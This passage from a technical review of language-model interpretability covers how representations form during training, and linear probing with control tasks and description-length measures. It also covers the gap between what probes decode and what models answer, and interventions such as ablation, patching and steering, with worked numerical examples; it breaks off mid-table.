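The influence of each part of the gradient is the rate at which its share of the update reduces this mismatch. Suppose the current reading is 0.2 and the final one is 1.0, which leaves a gap of 0.8. Each part's influence is the change it makes to the reading, multiplied by this gap. If the direct part raises the reading by 0.08, the pre-cached part raises it by 0.03 and the shared part lowers it by 0.01, their influences are 0.064, 0.024 and −0.008. Adding up each part's influence over all training steps gives its total influence.

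Every such total depends on the chosen direction. A probe may detect a property that is only correlated with the intended one, and another probe for the same property could give different totals. The direction also comes from the finished model, so the measure can miss a stage of training in which the model stored the property in a different direction.

### Why Othello-GPT's internal board has weak squares

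Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on 5.12 million random Othello games. They called an occupied square useful in a given position if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. Linear probes decoded useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part of the gradient.

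| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning clearly helped the model represent squares that affect the next move but had no detectable effect on how it represented the others. Pre-caching and circuit sharing still provided a positive signal for those squares. These results explain why a probe can recover the whole board and why the models of Vafa and colleagues tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

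Judging by the midpoints of the intervals, circuit sharing contributed more than three times as much as pre-caching to the representation of squares that do not affect the next move. This makes sense because in Othello a disc that is irrelevant at one move is often relevant at another, and the same weights handle both. Pre-caching may still be more important than its small influence suggests. When the researchers trained an Othello model myopically, training became unstable, the model never predicted as well as the normal one, and probes recovered much less of the board.

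The intervals come from a single training run, so they do not reflect how much the results would vary between runs. They cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. The measurements were also noisy and changed over the course of a game.

### Language models

The same group trained four-layer language models on 64-token excerpts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Myopic models had an average loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normal ones, so they typically gave the correct next token less than half the probability that normal models gave it. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model, and direct learning influenced these properties more than pre-caching did at every layer.

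The result was different for a token's distance from the start of its original story. In the middle layers, pre-caching influenced the representation of this property more than direct learning did, and its effect began partway through training. So direct learning seems to be enough for simple syntax, while some broader properties of a text seem to depend on pre-caching. However, only one such property was tested. The loss gap also shows that myopic models lack something useful, but not what it is.

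Retraining a large model twice takes too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues estimated the balance between pre-caching and direct learning from the finished weights of the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They obtained features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. They removed one feature at one position and divided the total change in the predictions of later tokens by the change in the prediction of the next token. A high ratio suggests pre-caching and a low one direct learning.

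Among 14,565 features, those related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were more common at both extremes of the ratio. A feature for class and method definitions had a ratio of about 13,700, while one for the article "An" had a ratio of 0.011. The high ratio fits the fact that a definition can affect a program many lines later. The estimate assumes that the model predicts its data perfectly. It also applies only near the end of training, so it cannot establish how a feature originally formed.

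Activations can carry information about later tokens without pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to several places ahead from Gemma's activations, and the maps relied less on features with high ratios than on features with low ones. They take this as support for what Wu and colleagues call the breadcrumbs hypothesis, that features that help predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones. Because this result only concerns what a linear map can read, testing whether trained language models plan ahead requires interventions.

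### Representations that appear before the output uses them

Researchers study when a representation appears by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Most of this work uses Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, which published checkpoints from across 143,000 training steps. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that representations appear at the same points in training in much larger models.

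Many studies date an ability by the first checkpoint at which a model gives correct answers. As He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, point out, such answers depend on the unembedding, which also changes during training. If $h$ is the final activation and $w$ is a token's unembedding vector, the token's logit changes between two checkpoints by

$$\Delta h\cdot w+h\cdot\Delta w+\Delta h\cdot\Delta w$$

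A correct answer can therefore appear because the activation changed, because the unembedding changed, or because both did.

He and colleagues tested this with 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", after which a model should prefer "are" to "is". They trained probes to read from the final activation whether the subject was singular or plural. They also scored each checkpoint's activations with its own unembedding and with unembeddings from other intermediate checkpoints. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50.

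| Model | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own unembedding, step 512 | Best borrowed unembedding, step 512 | Own unembedding, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

At step 512, less than 0.5% of the way through training, the subject's number was decodable but did not help the models choose the verb. Their choices had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint compared, so the exact length of the lag is unknown. On some harder sentences, verb choice still lagged behind decoding at the end of training. After prompts such as "The author that admires the senators", the finished Pythia-1B chose the right verb 79% of the time, although a probe could read the subject's number almost perfectly.

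Probe results from the untrained model (step 0) are an important control. On a task where Pythia-6.9B had to pick the larger of two numbers, a probe scored 0.86 before the model had any training, probably because the probe could learn a value for each number from its token. A gap between the probe's score and the model's output score on that task is therefore not evidence that the model learned to compare numbers.

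Borrowing an unembedding from another training step also tests whether the activations are generally ahead of the model's own unembedding. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, replacing Pythia-1B's unembedding with the one from step 1,000 reduced the loss by 1.50 nats (the unit of a loss based on natural logarithms) for activations from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for those from step 512. But English made up only 2.3% of the test tokens and nearly all of the training data. For English alone, the best borrowed unembeddings reduced the loss by only about 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 nats at step 512, and the one from step 1,000 increased the loss at step 256 by 0.73 nats. The large average gain therefore comes mostly from languages that were rare in training.

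A slow unembedding also cannot fully explain the lag in verb agreement, because at step 512 none of the borrowed unembeddings did better than chance. A probe could find a direction in the activations that separated singular from plural subjects, but that direction did not yet raise the right verb's logit. The activations probably had to change as well before the model could use the subject's number in its output.

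To test whether the unembedding's learning rate affects the lag, He and colleagues trained several 31-million-parameter models that differed only in that rate. They compared a probe for how common the next token is with each model's own predictions. The gap between the two closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. Early in training, the model with the highest rate had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the normal one, but the final losses of all the models were within 0.06 nats of each other. Each setting had only one run, but the experiment is evidence that the unembedding's learning rate affects when a representation shows up in the output, and a reason not to judge training methods by their early results alone.

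### When the loss acts on a concept

A probe can date the point at which a concept becomes readable, but the loss may act on that concept before or after this point. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, introduced a measure called Concept Energy to separate the two. They use probes to find the directions that encode a concept, then calculate the share $\pi$ of the squared loss gradient that lies in those directions. If the concept occupies $k$ of $d$ dimensions, its share relative to a random set of directions is

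$$\mathrm{OE}=\log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

Concept Energy is this value minus the same value for a control probe trained on arbitrary labels. For example, ten directions out of 1,000 would receive 1% of the gradient by chance. If the concept's directions receive 4% and the control probe's receive 2%, the values are 2 and 1, and Concept Energy is 1.

Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 concepts, including parts of speech, types of noun and word frequency, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. This order depends heavily on which point in the Concept Energy curve is used. The counts fell to 8 and 7 with the highest peak instead of the first, and to 4 and 4 with the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated.

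That choice has less effect on the evidence that the loss keeps acting on a concept after it becomes readable. From step 64 onwards, Concept Energy was positive in about 90% of measurements, and nearly half of the layer-by-layer curves had more than one peak. Probe accuracy usually rises and then levels off, so it doesn't show these later changes.

For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, decodability rose fastest around step 300, Concept Energy peaked at about step 360, and accuracy on a separate grammar test rose fastest around step 1,400. This agrees with the lag that He and colleagues found. However, part of the early rise in decodability may come from the last word before the verb, because a baseline that used only that word was right 85% of the time, and the probe did not reach 93% until about step 1,000.

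A property can also remain decodable from a model's activations after the model's output stops following it. Pythia-1B's predictions matched word frequencies most closely at training step 128, then moved away from them as the model learned to use context. Word frequency remained easy to decode from its activations for the rest of training.

Concept Energy uses the gradient of each position's next-token loss with respect to the activation at that position. It ignores the losses on later tokens, so it leaves out what Rofin and colleagues call pre-caching and would underestimate the training signal for a concept that mainly helps with later tokens. Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy measures how gradients align and is not evidence that a model uses a concept.

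### Phases in the geometry of activations

Researchers can also follow training without choosing any concept. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions the final activations vary in. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

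If variance is spread evenly over four directions, the effective rank is 4. If one direction holds 97% of the variance and the other three hold 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

In the Pythia and OLMo-2 models studied, the loss fell almost steadily, while the effective rank changed in three phases. It collapsed during the opening steps, when the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold as the models' predictions moved closer to the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Finally, it fell again as the variance concentrated in fewer directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came in this last phase.

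Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a small linear model that learns to classify tokens. The model first separates the common tokens, then fits the rare ones mostly into directions that are already strong. The final concentration disappeared when all tokens were equally common or when the model had enough dimensions for every token. Unequal token frequencies combined with too few dimensions are therefore a plausible cause of the phases in language models, though the linear model leaves out attention and any other use of context.

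Directions with little variance can be essential to a model's output. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance, Pythia-1B's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 0.838 to 0.225. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 0.849. A drop in effective rank therefore does not mean that the model has discarded information. The phases do not show which directions matter, and their link to particular abilities is only a correlation.

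Two later papers looked for the phases in other settings. *Logic Before Language* (2026) found a similar expansion and compression in models trained on formal logic before ordinary text, but the timing differed between layers. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a model trained from random weights on numerical time series went through the early collapse and expansion, while one already trained on language seemed to skip the collapse.

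The geometry continues to change after pretraining. In an eight-billion-parameter model based on LLaMA-3.1, Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose during training on example instructions and on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The reinforcement learning made the model more likely to solve a mathematics problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256, which suggests its answers became less varied.

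## Probing: what can be read from the activations of trained language models

The studies of training relied heavily on probes to determine when a representation appeared. Probes are easy to train and often get high scores, but the scores are harder to interpret, and researchers have argued about them since at least 2019.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations distinguish singular from plural nouns. As in the belief-state experiments, we copy activations from the model, here from one layer at each noun, and attach the correct label to each copy. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the probe learns. Wang and colleagues write a linear probe as

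$$p(y\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W(h-\bar h)+b\big)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\bar h$ is the average activation in the training set, $W$ has one row of weights for each label, and $b$ has one constant for each label. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss on the correct labels. For a numerical property such as word frequency, the probe is a weighted sum, $w\cdot(h-\bar h)+b$. Its usual score is R², the share of the property's variance that the probe explains.

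With two labels, the probe amounts to a single direction $w$. In this example the activations have two numbers, all invented, and the direction is (−2, 2):

| Word | Activation | Activation minus average | Dot product with $w$ | Probability of "plural" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (−0.5, −1.5) | −2 | 0.12 |
| dog | (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | −2 | 0.12 |
| cats | (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.88 |
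| dogs | (2, 3) | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.88 |

The probe classifies all four words correctly, but it was trained on them. A real test needs words that were not in the training set, such as "horse" at (3, 2) and "horses" at (3, 4). Their dot products are −2 and 2, so the probe classifies both correctly. New sentences containing "cat" and "dogs" would be a weaker test, because a probe that had only memorised a label for each word would also pass.

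A property may be easy to read in one layer and hard to read in another, so researchers usually fit a separate probe to each layer. Reporting only the best test score overstates the result, and they should choose the layer on separate data instead. The choice of labels also affects the score. Linear probes on Othello-GPT did badly when discs were labelled "black" or "white" and almost perfectly when they were labelled "mine" or "yours". A low score may therefore mean only that the experimenter probed for the wrong property.

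### Parts of speech and syntax trees

Some early probes tested for parts of speech. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a recurrent language model trained on 5.5 billion words. They trained a linear probe on ELMo's first layer using 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The probe chose the right tag for 97.2% of words in other sentences. It classified each occurrence of a word separately, whereas Elman's clusters depended on averaging a word's activations.

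Syntax is harder to probe because a sentence's structure is a tree rather than a label. In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to another word. In "the cat sat", "the" attaches to "cat" and "cat" attaches to "sat". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, turned the tree into distances by counting the edges between each pair of words. Their structural probe learns a matrix $B$ that maps activations into a new space where the squared distance

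$$d_B(u,v)=\lVert B(h_u-h_v)\rVert^2$$

is as close as possible to the number of edges between words $u$ and $v$.

Squared distance works because each edge can have its own perpendicular direction. If "cat" is at (0, 0), "the" at (1, 0) and "sat" at (0, 1), the squared distances are 1 for each edge and 2 between "the" and "sat", which matches the tree exactly. Some trees cannot be matched with ordinary distances. To recover the tree of a new sentence, an algorithm joins all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of those links that are true edges, so one wrong link out of the five in a six-word sentence gives 80%.

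Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and for BERT, an early transformer, but not for their baselines. They took this as evidence that the geometry of the activations implicitly contains whole syntax trees. The same matrix $B$ has to work for every sentence, so the probe can't fit each tree separately.

Researchers have since extended this probe. Distances don't show which word depends on which, or how, so *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a "polar" probe, which predicts the direction and type of each edge. *Derivational Probing* (2025) examines how the tree builds up from layer to layer. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) measures how readable each type of relation is, because an average over all edges can hide the relations that are hard to read. The average can also overstate how well a probe works. Many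 edges join neighbouring words, so linking each word to the next recovers part of most trees, and the whole tree for a short sentence such as "the cat sat".

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) looked for phases, which are units from another theory of syntax and are not marked in the probe's training trees. The probe's distances differed between sentence types by roughly 0.1 to 0.5, a modest 5% to 20% of the typical distance of 2 to 3.

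A more serious problem is that syntax probes may reveal little about behaviour. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe and found that their results did not explain how well models do on targeted tests of grammar. Similarly, He and colleagues found that a subject's number could be decoded before the model could use it to choose a verb.

### Places, dates and truth

Later work moved from grammar to facts about the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events and people from the activations of LLaMA-2 models. However, a location probe could score fairly well even if the activations only grouped names by country, because it could learn each country's average coordinates from the training labels. Withholding whole countries from the training set is a better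 test than withholding individual cities, because the probe can't learn the average coordinates of a country for which it has no labels.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports linear structure in language models' activations that separates true statements from false ones. True statements also tend to be more familiar and more plausible than false ones, so a probe trained on well-known facts may detect plausibility instead of truth. To tell the two apart, researchers need items whose correct answer is implausible, such as questions about a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer.

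### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the representation encodes the property or only that the probe has learned the task from its labels. If an activation preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. The experimenter might then credit the model with something the probe learned.

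To measure this, they introduced control tasks. For parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn according to how common the real tags are. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, whatever its role there. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its two accuracies:

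$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The four words in the earlier example show how probes can differ in this respect. Suppose "cat" and "dogs" receive tag A, and "dog" and "cats" receive tag B. A linear probe can't learn these tags, because the two A words and the two B words have the same midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), so no straight line can separate the groups. A probe with a hidden layer can learn the tags by computing how far the second number is from 1.5. That distance is 1.5 for both A words and 0.5 for both B words. The two probes would distinguish singular from plural equally well.

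Linear probes can also memorise a great deal, because real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
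| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Cutting the layer to ten units removed much of the memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Smaller training sets and penalties on large weights could also reduce memorisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to limit probe complexity, lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

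Selectivity was much lower when the probe had to find the word that each word attaches to. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The simplest probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so it learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the syntax. Its 3.3-point gain on the real task could come from syntax that the model stores nonlinearly or from the probe's greater capacity, and selectivity doesn't show which.

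Control tasks can also change conclusions about where a model represents something. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with tagging because many words have the same tag in most contexts.

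### What a control task leaves out

A control task isolates what the probe can learn by itself only if the representation holds no information about the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges that assumption. Its method, which replaces the conventional probe with prompts, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the same work suggested the opposite. The random tags are fixed for each word, so any representation that identifies the word also determines its tag. A high control score may therefore reflect easily readable word identity as well as a powerful probe.

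A control task also tests only for the shortcut that it imitates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would lead to the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore gave all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes scored higher than the second control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

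In some small artificial tasks, a control can rule out memorisation almost completely. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swapped entire sequences of labels between inputs as a control in tasks such as tracking the order of three objects. The control probes stayed at the level expected from position alone, which was 0.18 on the three-object task. The weakest real probe on that task scored 0.94.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. That claim is too strong if the data contain another shortcut that the control ignores. For example, a probe that only detects how a question is phrased would still have high selectivity against a control that assigns random labels to individual words.

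### Description length and mutual information

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how difficult it is for a probe to predict labels from activations, as well as how accurate its predictions are. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. But Bob also needs the probe, so the total length includes the bits used to communicate it, directly or indirectly.

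In the method called online coding, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of labels without compression, and both of them train the same probe on it. They use this probe to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_1,\dots,t_S$ are the points where the blocks end, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the total length is

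$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Suppose there are eight yes-or-no labels to encode. The first two take one bit each. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next two, they take 0.32 bits each. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for each of the last four after retraining, they take 0.07 bits each. The total is about 2.9 bits, compared with 8 without a probe. Labels that the probe learns only after many examples would take more bits, even if it eventually learned them perfectly.

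Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using the probe with two large hidden layers. The table shows code lengths in thousands of bits (kbits) from a second method, variational coding, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Layer 0 comes before ELMo's recurrent layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
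|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the real tags had a shorter description. At layer 1, the two accuracies differed by only 5.6 points, while the random tags took more than five times as many bits to describe. Online coding gave similar results, with 96 kbits for the real tags and 515 kbits for the random ones at layer 1. Description length was stable across ten probe settings, so experimenters didn't need to search for a selective probe.

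The two approaches lead to different conclusions about which layer represents parts of speech better. Selectivity is higher at layer 2, but the real tags have a shorter description length at layer 1. Selectivity subtracts a control score, so it is lower for a layer from which word identity is easy to read, while the description length of the real tags is not adjusted for this.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between reading a property and learning the task. They took the goal of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the property $T$. A probe's average loss is never lower than the uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known, so

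$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)\;\ge\;H(T)-\text{loss of the probe}$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If a property has one bit of uncertainty and the probe's loss is 0.4 bits, the representation contains at least 0.6 bits about the property. A better probe can only bring this estimate closer to the true value. On this view, experimenters should use the best probe available, however complex, and restricting it makes no sense.

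The argument is correct for mutual information, but it makes mutual information a poor goal for probing. A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the text does. If no information is lost, every layer is as informative as the raw input. Pimentel and colleagues themselves concluded that, in a certain sense, probing may not be well grounded. Researchers usually want to know whether a model has put the property into a form that is easy to extract, perhaps by its own later layers. Description length and restricted probes address that question, although neither can show that later layers actually use the property.

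*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) brings controls into the information-theoretic approach, arguing that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to build one. It recommends using a control rather than relying on a probe's loss alone.

### The gap between what is encoded and what the model answers

If a probe can read the correct answer from a model's activations, the model may still answer incorrectly. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, measured this difference with questions from CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They used 80 items in which the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense, as in the smoking story. The gap is

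$$\Delta=\text{accuracy of the probe}-\text{accuracy of the model's yes/no answer}$$

Both accuracies come from the same run and are measured at the last token of the prompt. Ding and Zhang trained the probe only on items where the evidence agrees with common sense, then froze it. A probe that had learned to detect common sense would therefore fail on the 80 test items.

Across nine chat models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy was between 96.9% and 100%. The models' own answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. The gap between probe and answer accuracy ranged from 47 to 62 percentage points and did not close in larger models. It also appeared in the version of Qwen2.5-7B without chat training, where the probe was right 99.4% of the time and the model's answers 48.7% of the time.

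Ding and Zhang ran several controls:

- The gap does not depend on picking the best layer. The probe still scored at least 0.919 at layers 8 and 16, which they had fixed in advance.
- Random labels attached to each pair of causes and effects gave control accuracies of 0.64 to 0.69, for a selectivity of 0.30 to 0.36. Only 13 of the 31 pairs occurred in both training and test items, however, so memorisation could not have taken the control much higher.
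- With five different wordings of the prompt and a new probe for each, the gap was between 0.26 and 0.46.

These results are evidence of a gap, but they don't fully support Ding and Zhang's interpretation that the models fall back on common sense. A model that did so consistently should get almost all of these items wrong, yet most of the models were right about half the time, and two answered "yes" to every question. It's more accurate to say that these models' answers didn't depend on the evidence.

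The probe may also have learned something simpler than causal direction. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels were partly confounded with the format of the question, and they base their claim about the probe on a stricter set of items that separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe and the model's answers were both right on all of these items, so the cleanest evidence for the probe comes from questions where it is no more accurate than the model's answers. When they left two related types of item out of the probe's training, the probe's accuracy on one of them fell to 0.083, while the model still answered every question correctly.

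The answer format also made a large difference. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B was right 17.5% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, and 100% of the time when asked to choose between two causal directions labelled A and B. The correct answer was always "yes" in the first format and always A in the second, so a preference for "no" and for A could have inflated the difference. A general preference for A can't fully explain it, because accuracy stayed below 40% when A stood for "yes" and B for "no". A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant information, and a successful probe is weak evidence that it can use that information when answering.

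### Probes under changed conditions

A probe's score applies to data like those in its test set. Ding and Zhang's probes did much worse when the same questions were worded differently, with an average accuracy of 0.672. On CounterBench, another set of causal questions, a probe trained on CLadder scored 0.844 and 0.913 on two types of item at layer 24, but only 0.506 and 0.606 at layer 16. Ding and Zhang chose layer 24 after seeing these results, so the higher figures are probably too optimistic.

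In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the mechanism behind the data. Each prompt gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a record of experiments in which actions affected certain variables after certain delays, then asked a yes-or-no question about what an action directly affects or how long the effect takes. They trained probes on 504 questions from 12 families of generated systems and tested them on 360 questions from six other families. They gave the actions and states random neutral names so that the probes could not identify a mechanism by its name.

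The scores below are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Original mechanisms | After renaming | Changed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.583 |
| Nonlinear probe, last layer | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| Wording of the question only | 0.736 | 0.611 | 0.000 |
| Model's own yes/no scores | 0.653 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
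| Fixed rule comparing the recorded experiments | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The linear probe was far better than the model's own answers on the original mechanisms, much as in Ding and Zhang's experiment. When the delay changed, the probe was only slightly better than guessing. The fixed rule still found the correct answer every time, so the prompts still contained it.

The wording baseline suggests one reason for the drop. It scored 0.736 on the original mechanisms without any record of the experiments, so the answer was partly predictable from the phrasing of the question. With the changed delay it got everything wrong, as would happen if it had learned to associate certain phrasings with the old delay. The nonlinear probe's score of 0.250 is also well below chance, which is consistent with a similar shortcut. Probes used to monitor deployed models carry the same risk, because the inputs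 will differ from those the probes were trained on.

The activations may still contain information about the new delay despite the drop to 0.583, because by Pimentel and colleagues' inequality a poor probe gives only a low lower bound on the information present. The model may represent the new delay in a direction that the probe did not find when trained on the original delays, or it may not represent it at that position at all. A probe trained on many delays and tested on new ones would help distinguish these possibilities.

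## Interventions: whether the model uses what can be read

To test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read, researchers change an activation partway through a run and see whether the output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT's internal board. Researchers now use the same methods to test a more contentious claim, that language models plan their output several words ahead.

### Ablation, patching and steering

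Let $h$ be the activation at one layer and position, and let $u$ be a direction of length one. Ablation removes whatever the activation holds along that direction:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u$$

If readings along $u$ are usually far from zero, setting one to zero produces an unusual activation, so experimenters sometimes set it to its average over many inputs instead.

Patching needs two inputs. The experimenter runs the model on a source input, saves an activation $h_{\text{src}}$, and puts it in the same place while the model processes the other input. The later layers then continue from the substitute. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, also describe patching along a single direction, which leaves the rest of the activation unchanged:

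$$h'=h+\big((h_{\text{src}}-h)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

A common choice for $v$ is the average activation for inputs with some property minus the average for inputs without it.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) defines the causal effect of such a change as $\Delta=F(h')-F(h)$, where $F$ is any output of interest, such as a logit.

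For example, "The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Suppose that one layer's activation at the noun is (−1, −1) for "key" and (1, 1) for "keys". The later layers compute the log-odds of "are" over "is" as three times the first coordinate and ignore the second. A probe could tell perfectly from either coordinate whether the subject is singular or plural. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the activation for "key". All values are invented, and the probabilities count only the two verbs.

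| Change | New activation | Log-odds of "are" | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| Ablate the first number | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Patch both numbers from "keys" | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Patch the first number only | (1, −1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Patch the second number only | (−1, 1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| Steer with $v=(2,2)$, $\alpha=0.25$ | (−0.5, −0.5) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
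| Steer with $v=(2,2)$, $\alpha=1.5$ | (2, 2) | 6 | above 0.99 |

Patching both numbers has an effect of 3 − (−3) = 6. Patching them one at a time shows that the whole effect comes from the first.

A positive result means that the later layers can act on the difference between the two activations, at least for these inputs. The property of interest may not be the cause, because the patch also carries over other differences between the inputs. A positive result also doesn't show that the model holds the information only there.

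A negative result applies only to the location, inputs and output tested. The model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or a later layer may rebuild what the experimenter removed, as Othello-GPT's later layers partly did. Ablating a direction can also leave behind information that the model stores nonlinearly.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran an early and influential test of whether models use what probes can read. They studied BERT, which predicts words from the context on both sides. For each grammatical property, they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used from BERT's activations, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random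 directions.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This is high because the word itself was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
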